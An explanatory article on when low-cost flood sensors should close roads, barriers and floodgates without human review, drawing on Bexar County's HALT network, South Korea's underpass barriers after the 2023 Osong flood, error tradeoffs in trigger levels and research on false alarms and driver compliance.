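# When should low-cost sensors be allowed to close roads and floodgates without human review?

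## What does it mean for a cheap sensor to act alone?

An automatic flood closure is a road barrier or floodgate that moves when an instrument measures high water, without anyone checking the measurement first. Counties install such barriers at low-water crossings, where a road crosses a stream bed at or near water level and flooding is normal after heavy rain. Hydrologist Hatim Sharif estimates in Carrier Management (2025) that Texas has more than 3,000 places where roads cross waterways without a bridge or culvert. Bexar County, which contains San Antonio, has over 300 low-water crossings, according to AEM's *Bexar County automates flood detection to protect drivers on flooded roadways* (2022), a case study from the company whose brand supplies the county's equipment. A road crew cannot barricade them all in the minutes before a flash flood covers the roads.

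A sensor "acts alone" when its measurements trigger an actuator without human review, meaning that no person checks the evidence first. The actuator is the part that changes something physical, such as a barrier arm, a gate motor or a warning light. An edge sensor measures at the site and can process its readings there, without a control room or a data centre. People still choose the site and the water depth at which the road closes beforehand.

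### Why shallow water closes a road

In *Six inches of water can be deadly*, written for the Texas Department of Transportation, Devereux (2026) writes that six inches (15 cm) of swift water can make a driver lose control of even a heavy pickup. San Antonio Report (2026) cites the National Weather Service as saying that about 12 inches (30 cm) of moving water can carry away most vehicles, including trucks and SUVs. The Municipal's *Safe to proceed* puts that threshold at two feet. Differences in vehicle weight and ground clearance probably explain part of the gap.

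A rough calculation shows why the depths are so small. For a 1,500 kg car that covers about 8 square metres, each centimetre of water above the underside displaces about 80 kg of water and takes the same load off the tyres. The car floats when the water is about 19 cm above its underside. With 15 cm of ground clearance, that is 34 cm, or 13 inches, of water on the road. The calculation treats the car as a watertight box, which it is not, but the tyres lose their grip against the current well before the car floats.

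The share of flood deaths that occur in vehicles varies by year and by source. The National Weather Service's most recent official table, *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026), lists 230 deaths in the United States, 66 of them (28.7 percent) in vehicles. Texas lowers that share because it had 144 of the deaths, mostly among campers, people at home and people in the "other" category, and only 20 in vehicles. In the rest of the country, 46 of 86 deaths were in vehicles. The national share was 23.5 percent in *2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2025) and 37.1 percent, or 26 of 70 deaths, in *2023 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2024). However, Butler Eagle's *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities* gives another Weather Service tally for 2023, in which 42 of 79 victims were driving. Sharif's long-run study, which starts in 1959, puts the share in cars and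 trucks at nearly 58 percent. Road barriers can therefore address a large part of the problem, but in a year like 2025 most victims died in places where a road barrier would not have protected them.

### One closure, step by step

The first step is to measure. FloodNet, a network of street sensors in New York City, uses a small ultrasonic unit on a pole. The unit sends a pulse of sound downwards, times the echo and converts the time into a distance (Mydlarz, Challagonda and colleagues, *FloodNet*, 2023). Depth is the distance to the dry street minus the distance to the water. From a height of 3 m, 15 cm of water brings the echo back a little under a thousandth of a second early. The unit takes a reading every 60 seconds, and its maker states that it is accurate to within 15 mm at that height. Other designs touch the water. In Dickinson, North Dakota, a pair of steel electrodes works as a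 switch, and current flows to the warning lights when the electrodes get wet (The Municipal, *How a new system in Dickinson, N.D., gives residents real-time flood alerts*, 2021).

Next the device compares the reading with its trigger level, the water level at which it acts. Hays County, Texas, chose two trigger levels for the signs at 16 crossings, which start flashing when two inches of water cover the lowest point of the road and give a second indication at six inches, according to FEMA's *A Mitigation Measure Designed to Save Lives*. If the reading is over the trigger level, the device sends a command. In the system that Bexar County began installing in 2007, a master gauge at the stream radios the command to solar-powered stations along the road, which switch on beacons or lower gates.

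After the gauge sends the command to close the road, a person or device has to confirm that the arm moved, since a motor can stall or a parked truck can hold the arm up. AEM's software offers two-way gate control, and cameras at the site let staff check the arm. Staff then get texts and emails, and Bexar County's gate data now goes to Google Maps and Waze, which route drivers around the closure, as Texas Public Radio's *Bexar County and the San Antonio River Authority unveil interactive flood safety* (2026) describes.

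The last step is the reset. Dickinson's lights stop when the electrodes dry out. A barrier that followed the same rule would go up and down repeatedly as waves crossed the trigger level, so Bexar's master gauge has an upper threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. The stricter alternative is a latching device, which stays in the triggered position until a person or a separate rule resets it.

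### What "cheap" refers to

"Low-cost" describes the price of the device that takes the measurements. A FloodNet sensor costs under $300, according to NYU Tandon's *New York City's flood sensors inspire global networks to monitor street-level flooding*. The Water Environment Federation's *U.S. DHS Develops Low-Cost, High-Accuracy Flood Sensor Networks* (2020) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security developed another for under $1,000, up to 20 times cheaper than permanent flood sensors on the market. A conventional US Geological Survey stream gauge cost $32,500 to install in 2017 and $18,850 a year to run, according to Internet of Water's *Stream gage data improves flood management*.

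Automatic gates cost much more than cheap sensors. A list of San Antonio's planned needs puts each automatic closing gate at $80,000 and each new crossing gauge at $20,000 (reproduced by Kugle, 2025, in *North San Antonio*). Small towns can spend less. Llano, Texas, budgeted about $43,000 for lights, solar-powered sensors and a barrier gate on one street, most of it from a Lower Colorado River Authority (LCRA) grant. Even so, a $300 sensor saves a county little at any one gated crossing, but at that price the county can afford several sensors at the same crossing and can put sensors at places that would otherwise have none.

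### How far the device may go

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes a ten-step scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. It runs from step 1, where the person does everything, to step 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. Five authority levels are enough for floods. The table shows one imaginary crossing under each of them when the water reaches the trigger level.

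| Authority level | What happens at the crossing | Nearest step of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The depth appears on a dashboard, and staff work out what to do | 1 |
| Recommend | The duty officer gets a message proposing a closure | 4 |
| Act after approval | The closing command waits until the officer presses a button | 5 |
| Act unless vetoed | A two-minute countdown starts, and the arm drops unless the officer cancels | 6 |
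| Act and then report | The arm drops, and the officer gets a message | 7 |

The countdown in the fourth row is a veto window. Steps 8 to 10 describe computers that inform people only when asked, only when the computer decides to, or not at all. These steps don't suit road closures, because somebody has to know where the road is shut.

Real systems fall at both ends of the table. The 45 roadside sensors planned for Hampton Roads, Virginia, will only report, to a public dashboard and to Waze, according to WVTF's *Which roads flood in Hampton Roads?* (2026). In Fort Worth, flashers at 52 crossings warn drivers immediately while emails go to first responders, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Ft Worth Safety Action Plan* (2025). Two streets in Richmond, Virginia, have gates that drop automatically, according to the City of Richmond's *City installs high water detection system in two locations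 prone to flooding* (2023). It can be hard to tell which level a system has. Texas Public Radio describes Bexar County's new forecasting software as triggering closures automatically. San Antonio Report's account of the same launch describes something closer to a recommendation, in which the software will eventually help meteorologists and emergency managers determine when a crossing is about to flood, so that the road can close in time.

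A single level of automation also doesn't show which parts of the work a person still does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A county might let sensors measure and software analyse, but still send a crew to drag the barricade across. Or a motorist might phone in a flooded road and an officer lower the gate from a desk, so that only the last stage is automatic. The paper adds that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The officer who once drove to the crossing now watches alarms for a hundred crossings, and can fail in different ways.

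In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects to the whole ladder, calling it "mind-limiting" because it treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants both high. A flood barrier partly supports his view, since the county can set the trigger level, watch by camera and raise the arm remotely, even though the arm can drop without approval. But control before and after the event does not help a driver whom a wrong decision has already let through, so the question behind the ladder, whether anyone must agree before the arm moves, is still worth asking.

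### Two ways to be wrong

A missed closure occurs when a road or floodgate stays open, or closes too late, while the water is dangerous. A false closure occurs when a road or floodgate closes although there is no danger. Changing a sensor's trigger level to reduce one type of error increases the other.

Suppose that 15 cm of water is dangerous at some crossing and 5 cm is not, and that readings scatter around the true depth in a bell curve with a standard deviation σ. Write T for the trigger level and Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Then, for a single reading:

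- chance of a missed closure at 15 cm = Φ((T − 15)/σ)
- chance of a false closure at 5 cm = 1 − Φ((T − 5)/σ)

This example sets the measurement error σ at 4 cm, a deliberately pessimistic figure that allows for waves and for a sensor some way from the lowest point of the road. With the closure threshold T at 10 cm, the chances of a missed closure and a false closure are both about 11 percent. Lowering T to 7 cm cuts missed closures to 2 percent but raises false closures to 31 percent. Raising it to 13 cm does the reverse, with 31 percent missed and 2 percent false. Only a better measurement reduces both. If σ is halved to 2 cm and T stays at 10 cm, each chance falls below 1 percent.

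Waiting for repeated high readings filters out a single stray echo, but it also delays the closure, and a closure that comes too late counts as a missed one. A device that reads once a minute and needs three high readings in a row closes the road at least two minutes after the first.

Where to set T therefore depends on how much harm each error can do. If a closure is missed, someone can drown. A false closure usually means a detour, which can be long in some rural counties, as Whitney Katchmark of the Hampton Roads planning commission told WVTF. If a false closure delays an ambulance, someone can die too.

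### A fixed rule and a learned model

"Close at 15 cm" is a fixed rule. A technician can test it by raising a bucket of water under the sensor until the gate arm drops, and after an accident an investigator can check the log against the 15 cm threshold. Its weakness is that it reacts only to water that has already arrived. The older Bexar County gates used this kind of rule.

A learned model has no such number set by an engineer. Software fits the model to records of past storms so that it can use rainfall and upstream levels to predict a depth or a probability of flooding. It can give lead time, the interval between the first usable sign of a flood and the moment the site becomes dangerous, but no bucket test covers every combination of inputs. Forecasts can also come from hydraulic models, which Bexar County's officials refer to. These calculate from the shape of the land and the physics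 of flow how soon a given rainfall will put water over a given road. Any forecast, learned or not, can feed a fixed rule, such as closing if the predicted depth exceeds 15 cm.

### Five actions

Even at one site, whether a device may act alone depends on the action, because a mistake has different consequences for each one.

Warning lights leave the choice to the driver, and false alarms do little harm unless they are so frequent that drivers stop believing the lights. Closing a road goes further, "taking the decision out of the driver's hands", as Bexar County's manager, David Smith, told San Antonio Report about the new gate arms. In Texas, Devereux notes, a driver who ignores a barrier at a flooded crossing also risks a fine of up to $2,000 and 180 days in jail.

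Reopening the road differs from closing it because the dangerous mistake is raising the barrier arm too soon, while waiting only prolongs the detour. The water level is also weaker evidence for reopening than for closing, since a flood can wash away the roadbed, and a depth sensor may show that the water has gone without detecting the hole.

Closing a floodgate keeps water off the land behind it, but it may also trap a boat, or rain and river water that would have drained through the opening. Opening one releases water towards whoever is on the other side, and the release can't be undone.

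## How do automatic road closures work today, and do drivers obey them?

Bexar County's automatic flood warnings for drivers began in 2007 with four gauging sites on two roads, according to RPS Klotz Associates' *Low Water Crossing Study* (2017). The county has since expanded them into a network called HALT (High-water Alert Lifesaving Technology). South Korea's national programme is newer and has more barriers. After floodwater killed 14 people in an underpass at Osong in July 2023, the interior ministry made entry barriers mandatory at 402 underpasses. In both places, a barrier can close at a measured water level without human review. The protection this gives depends on whether drivers obey, because a determined driver can steer around a barrier arm.

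### How HALT closes a road

Each HALT site has two pressure transducers beside a low road or along a low bridge, according to *Bexar County High Water Detection System (HWDS)*, a project description by Kimley-Horn, the engineering firm that coordinated installation at 121 crossings. A pressure transducer measures the weight of the water above it, and 15 cm of water adds about 1.5 kilopascals. Air pressure can change by more than that as a storm passes, so the instrument has to subtract it, usually with a thin tube open to the air. The installer also has to know the sensor's height relative to the road. If the sensor is 80 cm below the road's lowest point, a reading of 95 cm means the water is 15 cm deep at that point.

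The sensors send their data by ALERT, a radio protocol that the National Weather Service developed in the 1970s. *Signing Strategies for Low-Water and Flood-Prone Highway Crossings* (Balke, Higgins and colleagues, 2011) explains that an ALERT station transmits when it detects a change, such as a 1 mm rise in the stream. The master station at the crossing then radios the beacons and, at some crossings, the barrier arms.

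RS&H, which designed part of the network, describes the trigger level only as "a certain depth" in *High-Water Detection (HALT) Keeps Motorists Safe in Flash Flood Alley* (2020). KENS 5, a San Antonio television station, reported in 2024 that the arms drop automatically but stay down until someone raises them by hand. In 2020 the county chose 15 gated sites for a trial of pan-and-zoom cameras, so that staff could check that the water had gone and no debris blocked the lanes before raising an arm.

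Officials get alerts when the water is about to overflow, when it reaches the brim and when it flows over. The public map at BexarFlood.org uses green for safe, yellow for rising water and red for closed, according to the San Antonio River Authority's *When Rivers Rise Fast*. Few drivers will see a change of colour in time. The county has about two million people, and about 3,700 subscribe to alerts for at least one crossing, San Antonio Report wrote in 2026, so the roadside equipment has to warn everyone else.

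HALT lowers the arms at crossings that have them, then reports the closure. At crossings with only beacons, it warns drivers, and a crew still has to close the road. The original system treated each crossing separately, unlike the forecast-based closures that Texas Public Radio describes. San Antonio Report's *Bexar County San Antonio River Authority lays plans for regional flood gate* (2025) describes new county gates that officials would close when they expected high water, with automatic closure as the eventual goal.

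The Texas Department of Transportation installed flashing lights without automatic gates at its own sites around San Antonio. *Best Practices for Road Weather Management* lists 20 of them, with six more due in 2012, at about $75,000 each. A computer beside the stream switches on the lights, while maintenance crews monitor water levels from their offices and drive out with barricades when flooding is imminent. But David Wegmann, an engineering manager for Bexar County, told RS&H that distance and flooded access roads made some rural crossings hard to barricade in time, and the county planned automatic gates at seven more sites for that reason.

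### How many crossings have arms

HALT's first large phase opened at 52 crossings in January 2013, according to Texas Public Radio's *HALT before driving through low water crossings* (2013). One was on Shepherd Road, where a flood had killed someone in 2007. Counts published since then conflict, mainly because they include different things.

| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Who reports it |
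|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Crossings at the launch | 52 | Texas Public Radio |
| September 2016 | HALT systems in the county | More than 150 | RPS Klotz Associates |
| October 2020 | Gated sites chosen for trial cameras | 15 | RS&H |
| July 2024 | Barrier arms | 50 | KENS 5 |
| May 2026 | Warning and gauge locations | 198, of which about 170 active | San Antonio Report |
| May 2026 | Locations with the new railroad-style arms | 15 | San Antonio Report |

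The 2026 figure of 15 locations is the closest to an official count, because county officials gave it at a public demonstration. However, it covers only the new railroad-style arms and may leave out older gates. The number of arms is also higher than the number of locations, because a two-way road needs at least one arm on each side of the water, so 50 arms would serve at most 25 crossings. The RS&H account is consistent with that limit, with 15 gated sites in 2020 and seven more on the way, or 22 in total if the two groups do not overlap.

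The 50 could also be a mistake. An early account in County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, counts 50 completed HALT sites, with lights or with lights and gates, and someone may later have mistaken that for the number of gate arms. KSAT's *Bexar County invests $21 million to update flood warning system* (2026) reports that the San Antonio River Authority is taking over the operation of the gauges. The authority mentions sensors at over 190 crossings but lights or gates only at "certain locations". The most likely total is between 15 and 25 gated crossings, or at most about one in eight HALT sites.

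The county's list of needs, which Kugle reproduces, includes 98 more automatic gates for crossings in the city of San Antonio, at a total of $7.84 million. Erin Cavazos, an engineering manager at the River Authority, told county commissioners in 2026 that the existing gauges probably cover a tenth of the area at risk.

### South Korea's underpass barriers

The Korean barriers close when the water inside an underpass rises above 15 cm, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Heavy Rain Chaos...' 6 out of 10 Underground Underpasses Lack Entry Blockage*. That is about six inches, the depth at which Texas officials warn that a driver can lose control. But water collects at the bottom of an underpass instead of flowing across the road as it does at a low-water crossing, and drivers coming down the ramp often can't see how deep it is. The barrier has to stand at the entrance, some distance from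 the sensor at the low point. Some cars will already have passed the barrier when it closes, and they need a way out.

At the Naepo Underpass in South Chungcheong Province, a barrier and an alarm activate automatically when the water reaches 15 cm. The Asia Business Daily's *Chungnam Province Installs Entry Blocking Facilities at Naepo Underpass* reports that staff can also operate the barrier by hand or remotely from a provincial construction office. Remote control lets them close the underpass earlier, for instance when a nearby river is about to overflow. The hand control still works if the link to the office fails, but it is inside the underpass, so someone must reach it before it floods.

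The province paid 900 million won for Naepo, or about $650,000 at the exchange rate Herald Business uses in its report on Daejeon. Daejeon, which has been fitting barriers since 2021, has a budget of 15 billion won, or 375 million won per underpass if it covers all 40 that need a barrier. San Antonio estimates that a gate and a new gauge together cost $100,000. The Korean sums probably buy more equipment, but they help explain why installation has been slow.

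In July 2024, a year after Osong, 164 of the 402 underpasses (41 percent) had barriers, according to figures the interior ministry gave to National Assembly member Yang Bu-nam. The ministry had selected the 402 from 995 underpasses nationwide, and its count left out those under the land ministry. North Chungcheong, the province that contains Osong, had fitted barriers at 22 of its 25. Seoul had fitted them at 35 of 59, Gyeonggi, the populous province around Seoul, at 23 of 112, and Daegu at none of its 21.

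The ministry planned 99 more by the end of 2024, which would have brought the total to 263, or 65 percent. It left the other 139 for later years, as local budgets allowed. By its own later count, Daejeon had installed barriers at 24 of 40 underpasses, not counting eight others it exempts because they drain naturally. These figures cover only installation, not how often the barriers closed, how often they closed wrongly or how many drivers got past them.

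### What drivers do at a closed road

Floods killed an average of 8.4 people a year in Texas from 2000 to 2006, 6.6 of them in vehicle-related incidents, according to National Weather Service data that Balke and colleagues reproduce. They write that in many cases the victims had ignored a barricade to avoid a long detour. Their summary does not say how many, and a count of victims cannot show what share of drivers obey barricades because it leaves out everyone who turned around.

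For *Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods*, Gissing, Haynes and colleagues (2016) observed drivers who reached a flooded road in New South Wales, Australia, that the authorities had closed with signs. Most of them drove into the water. The study covers only one road in one flood, and signs are easier to drive past than barrier arms.

High-water rescues recur at the same crossings. City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* ranks the city's crossings by the number of these rescues between 2015 and 2025. It lists 12 on Ira Lee, ten on Sleepy Hollow at Sunburst and ten on Gibbs Sprawl at Rosillo Creek. The ranking does not separate drivers who passed a barricade from drivers who met an open road. That distinction would be the most useful information for a county deciding where to put arms, because an arm can do much more for a driver who had no warning than for one who passed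 a barricade.

Besides the detour, people drive in partly because they find it hard to judge how deep and fast the water is, especially when it is muddy or in the dark. Louder warnings may not help much. Cavazos told the commissioners that sirens "haven't worked very well with drivers". The River Authority designed its 2026 awareness campaign around research showing that warnings of personal danger often fail to stop people, so some of its messages are about damage to the car instead.

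When Balke and colleagues at Texas A&M's transportation institute reviewed Texas's sign manual, it had three signs for water, and they warned that drivers might not understand the difference because the wordings are so alike. WATER CROSSING marks a place where the road is normally under water. WATCH FOR WATER ON ROAD stays up all year where the road sometimes floods. WATER OVER ROAD should be visible only while water covers the road. The Federal Highway Administration found 30 states using a wide variety of flood messages. Permanent signs also don't show whether the road is flooded at the moment, even to drivers who pass them often.

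Balke and colleagues set out when a crossing needs an automatic warning. They start from four factors that the US Geological Survey recommends considering: how the watershed responds to rain, how often the site floods, how much life and property is at risk, and how much warning time there is. The case for automation is stronger when traffic is heavy or when warning time is too short for a crew to bring barricades. It is also stronger where flooding is rare, because local people forget that a road floods if it last flooded ten years ago. The proposed layouts range from static signs alone to flashing devices and an illuminated DO NOT ENTER sign.

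Researchers tested the signs by showing drivers pictures of flooded roads and asking whether they would continue, how risky it would be on a scale of one to five, and how many of five other drivers would go on. This is a good way to find out whether people understand a sign, but a poor way to predict what they will do at night when they are late and the detour is long.

### Do arms save lives?

Evidence that barrier arms prevent flood deaths is weak. AEM credits HALT with reducing deaths on Bexar County's roads, but it gives no figures and it sells the equipment. Tommy Calvert, a county commissioner, told KENS 5 in 2024 that no deaths had occurred except two on Graytown Road. He was speaking of the 2007 to 2017 flood control programme, which included the barriers. It is unclear which roads or years he meant, and the Graytown deaths happened in 2021, after the programme ended. The programme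 cost $500 million, of which only $10.3 million had gone to HALT by 2016, according to a San Antonio Report article that year, so drainage works could account for much of any improvement. In June 2025, a flood swept 15 vehicles off a road at Beitel Creek in San Antonio and 13 people died.

Even an accurate record of no deaths would prove little, because deaths at any one crossing are rare. Take the 6.6 vehicle-related deaths a year in Texas and Sharif's estimate of more than 3,000 crossings. If all those deaths had happened at crossings, the average crossing would have had at most 0.0022 deaths a year, or one in about 450 years. For 15 average crossings over ten years:

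- expected deaths if the arms do nothing = 15 × 10 × 0.0022 = 0.33
- chance of no deaths at all = e^(−0.33) = 72 percent

Counties put gate arms at dangerous crossings, so suppose that the 15 gated crossings would be ten times as deadly as the average without them. Together, these crossings would then have about 3.3 expected deaths in ten years if the arms had no effect, and about 1.65 if the arms halved the danger. A decade of records could not reliably distinguish between these two cases.

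Railway crossings have enough crashes to measure how much an arm adds to flashing lights. The Federal Highway Administration's *Railroad-Highway Grade Crossing Handbook* (2007) lists three studies in which adding automatic gates to flashing lights reduced crashes by 66 to 69 percent. Flood arms will probably do less well. A train clears the crossing within minutes and drivers know how dangerous it is, whereas a flood can keep the arm down for hours over water that looks shallow. Still, the railway studies suggest that an arm stops some drivers who would drive past a flashing light.

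A county could learn more from near misses than from deaths. Cameras at gated crossings could record how many drivers stop, turn round or steer around the arm, and the county could compare those counts with counts from crossings that have only beacons. It would have useful results after a few storms.

Automatic gates could also block emergency vehicles, a concern that maintenance staff in the Texas Department of Transportation's Austin district raised with RPS Klotz Associates. Beacons let an ambulance crew judge whether the water is safe to cross, but they also leave that decision to every other driver.

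### False alarms and obedience

Wegmann, an engineer, believes that warning systems which often report wrong data or do not work are worse than none, because the public cannot trust them. He offers no measurements to support this. Researchers have tested the idea, mostly with tornado warnings and laboratory tasks. They usually use the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a dangerous event.

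False closures can outnumber correct ones even if a device rarely makes a mistake. Suppose a crossing is dangerous on three days a year and the arm closes correctly on all of them. If it also closes wrongly on 1 percent of the other 362 days, it makes between three and four false closures a year. More than half of its closures are then false, and local drivers will remember that.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio in the area where each tornado struck. After controlling for other differences, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. But the study did not measure whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ from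 other places in ways the model did not account for.

For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which they controlled the false alarms. Over many simulated nights, participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and it froze. Participants whose advice contained more false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but giving participants the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

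Surveys disagree about whether false tornado alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. Residents who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of what they do.

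None of these studies tested drivers at a barrier, so the effect at a crossing could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because a driver in daylight can see at once that the road behind the arm is dry, whereas someone who shelters from a tornado may never learn how close it came. But the arm is also a physical obstacle, and a driver who doubts it still has to go around it, which could make the effect smaller. A county has good reason to fix a barrier that closes on dry roads every month, but cutting false closures from three a year to two probably won't change obedience much. The salting experiment suggests that showing drivers the evidence, such as the measured depth on a roadside sign, may work better. At least five states, including Texas, already use painted depth gauges.

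### The missing arm on Graytown Road

Drivers can also trust a barrier too much. The county had installed a HALT arm where Graytown Road dips into a ravine near St. Hedwig, a small city east of San Antonio. Someone had to raise the arm by hand after each flood. Calvert told KENS 5 that the county wanted St. Hedwig to do this, but the city did not have the staff. County workers removed the arm, which Calvert said they did without his knowledge.

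Before dawn one day in October 2021, floodwater on Graytown Road swept away and killed a five-year-old girl and a 52-year-old woman, who were in separate cars. Calvert said that "the family", without specifying which one, had thought it safe to cross because they knew the road had had an arm. This is a second-hand account from a politician seeking money for a replacement, and nobody can know what the arm would have done that morning. But the reasoning he attributes to the family is sensible for anyone who believes the road has a working arm.

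A calculation shows how much that belief is worth. Suppose that on a stormy night there is a 10 percent chance that the crossing is under dangerous water, and that a working arm fails to close on 5 percent of dangerous nights and closes wrongly on 5 percent of safe ones. Then:

- chance of danger when a working arm is up = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.6 percent
- chance of danger when the county has removed the arm = 10 percent

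A driver who does not know about the removal sees an open road in both cases and underestimates the danger by a factor of about 17. The more reliable the arm used to be, the greater the error. If an arm fails to close during a flood, the crossing can therefore be more dangerous than it would be in the same flood if it had never had an arm and drivers had learned to look at the water.

Equipment can disappear or stop working for mundane reasons. According to RPS Klotz Associates, San Antonio installed a high-water warning system for drivers in the 1980s, but the system and the city's rain and stream gauges fell into disrepair in the 1990s after a drought. The city did not start to reactivate them until the 2000s. At Graytown Road, the cause was the work of raising an arm a few times a year. Calvert said the county would install new arms there by August 2024 and that St. Hedwig had agreed to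 raise them when the water went down.

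## What is lost while a person decides?

Most accidents in which cars are submerged in central Japan's underpasses happen before the road manager has finished closing the road, according to a review of how managers prevent such accidents by the Chubu Regional Administrative Evaluation Bureau (2018), a branch of Japan's internal affairs ministry. The managers already kept lists of places likely to flood, but they struggled because sudden local downpours flooded roads sooner than they expected.

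### A time budget

Every step between the first sign of a flood and a closed road uses up some of the lead time:

- time to spare = lead time − (detect + notify + decide + travel + close)

If the result is below zero, the closure comes too late. The table applies the sum to one imaginary crossing. The detection time is for a sensor that reads once a minute and needs three high readings in a row. The other figures are assumptions, in minutes.

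| Step | Crew with barricades | Remote barrier, officer approves | Automatic barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notify | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Decide | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Close | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 11 | 3 |

The crew spends most of its time traveling. A remote-controlled barrier removes the trip while leaving the decision with a person, so some of the delay that seems to come from human review actually comes from driving to the site. Making the barrier automatic saves another eight minutes, or six with a two-minute veto window.

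These totals assume that only one site floods at a time. In June 2026, Kanto Regional Development Bureau's *Do Not Force Your Way Through Flooded Roads* (2026) counted 95 flood-prone places on roads in Chiba Prefecture, east of Tokyo. Road managers closed 58 road sections in the floods there that August, according to Cabinet Office's *Damage from the August 2026 Chiba Heavy Rain* (2026). If ten crews had to close 58 sections and needed 25 minutes for each, the last crews would finish after two and a half hours. Barriers closed by remote control would still have to wait their turn if one officer reviewed every alarm. At five minutes per alarm, the officer would decide on the tenth barrier after 50 minutes, whereas automatic barriers can all close at once.

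### Osong, 15 July 2023

The Gungpyeong 2 underpass at Osong, in the South Korean city of Cheongju, is about 600 metres from the Miho River. The authorities knew for more than four hours that the river was dangerous, but nobody closed the underpass before a levee failed and floodwater killed 14 people.

Most of the times below come from Daum's *Underpass flooding* (2023), a Korea Herald report. It lists the phone call at 6:34 p.m., evidently an error for a.m. The time for the critical river level comes from Asia Economy's *An Underpass That Turns into a Horror Space When It Rains*.

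| Time | Sign of danger | Minutes before the levee failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4:10 | The Geum River Flood Control Office issues a flood warning, the higher of its two levels | 270 |
| 6:30 | The river has reached a critical level, above the one for the warning | 130 |
| 6:34 | The office phones to ask for traffic control | 126 |
| About 7:00 | A villager sees a single excavator piling sand onto a temporary levee | About 100 |
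| 8:40 | The temporary levee fails | 0 |

Builders had removed part of the permanent levee to make room for a bridge project and replaced it with the temporary one. The villager said the water was already about 30 cm below the top. When the levee gave way, the underpass filled in about three minutes, trapping 15 vehicles. One was an express bus whose driver had changed his route because of the rain. All four of the underpass's drainage systems failed.

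If the reported times are right, the flood control office took about four minutes to pass on word that the river had reached the critical level, but it may have told the wrong people. The Korea Herald reported that the office phoned the city government, which denied getting the call, while Asia Economy reported that it informed the local district office. According to Lee's *Authorities criticized over botched response to flooded tunnel in Osong*, the province supervised the underpass, so someone at the city or the district would still have had to pass the message on.

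The province had also heard about the flood warning and had chosen to wait. A provincial official, Kang Jong-geun, told reporters that a flood warning did not always require a closure. "We review the overall road situation and make decisions based on close monitoring," he said. According to Daum, an official said staff had to see water in the middle of the underpass before they could start controlling traffic. But Moon Hyun-cheol, a professor of disaster management, argued that the law required the local government to restrict traffic. The interior ministry had also classed the underpass as one to close during heavy rain warnings.

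The barricade crew in the first table would have needed at most a third of the 126 minutes after the phone call. The people in charge used up the lead time waiting for stronger evidence, which they didn't get until the flood arrived. Osong therefore needed a rule that made somebody act on the river level more than it needed faster staff or a faster barrier.

### Would a 15 cm trigger have been fast enough?

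The authorities had planned to install an automatic barrier at Osong later in 2023. It would have blocked the entrance when the water reached a set level, normally 15 cm in South Korea.

A rough calculation shows what such a barrier could have done. Suppose that the underpass is 4.5 m high at its lowest point and fills at a steady rate in 180 seconds, so that the water rises 2.5 cm a second. Suppose too that the arm takes ten seconds to come down. Counting from the moment the water arrives:

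- water reaches the 15 cm trigger level after 6 seconds
- a typical car floats, at 34 cm, after about 14 seconds
- a barrier whose sensor measures continuously closes after 16 seconds
- a barrier whose sensor reads once a minute closes after 16 to 76 seconds
- a barrier that waits for three such readings in a row closes after 136 to 196 seconds

In the last case, the underpass is full or nearly full before the barrier arm is down. Even the fastest barrier closes at about the time cars at the bottom begin to float. It could have saved lives by keeping out drivers who arrived during the next two and a half minutes, but it would not have helped people already inside. The floor of a real underpass slopes down towards the middle, so the water there would have deepened even faster at first.

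The official's rule, which relied on a person watching, had the same weakness as the planned barrier, which relied on a sensor. Both would have closed the road only after water entered the underpass. Ham Eun-gu, a professor of fire and disaster safety, pointed out that underpasses usually flood with rain from the land around them, whereas the water at Osong came from a river. A sensor in the underpass suits the usual kind of flood, but protecting against a levee failure requires a trigger at the river. A barrier set to close at the river's critical level would have come down at about 6:30. For the next two hours and ten minutes, drivers would have seen a dry underpass behind it and probably thought the closure was a mistake.

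### How much time rain leaves

Three years before Osong, on 23 July 2020, rain of up to 80 mm an hour flooded the Choryang No. 1 underpass in Busan, and three people died in a vehicle. The weather service had issued a heavy rain warning an hour earlier, but city and district officials did not stop traffic, according to Daum. The fire authorities missed two calls reporting the accident and said they had received too many calls that day.

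An hour would again have been enough for a crew to put up barricades, if someone had sent one when the warning came. If the officials had instead waited for water on the road, their chances of closing it in time would have depended on how much land drained into the underpass. If that land covers 20 times the area of the underpass floor, the floor is flat and the pumps have stopped, rain of 80 mm an hour raises the water by 2.7 cm a minute. At that rate, a typical car floats seven minutes after the water reaches 15 cm.

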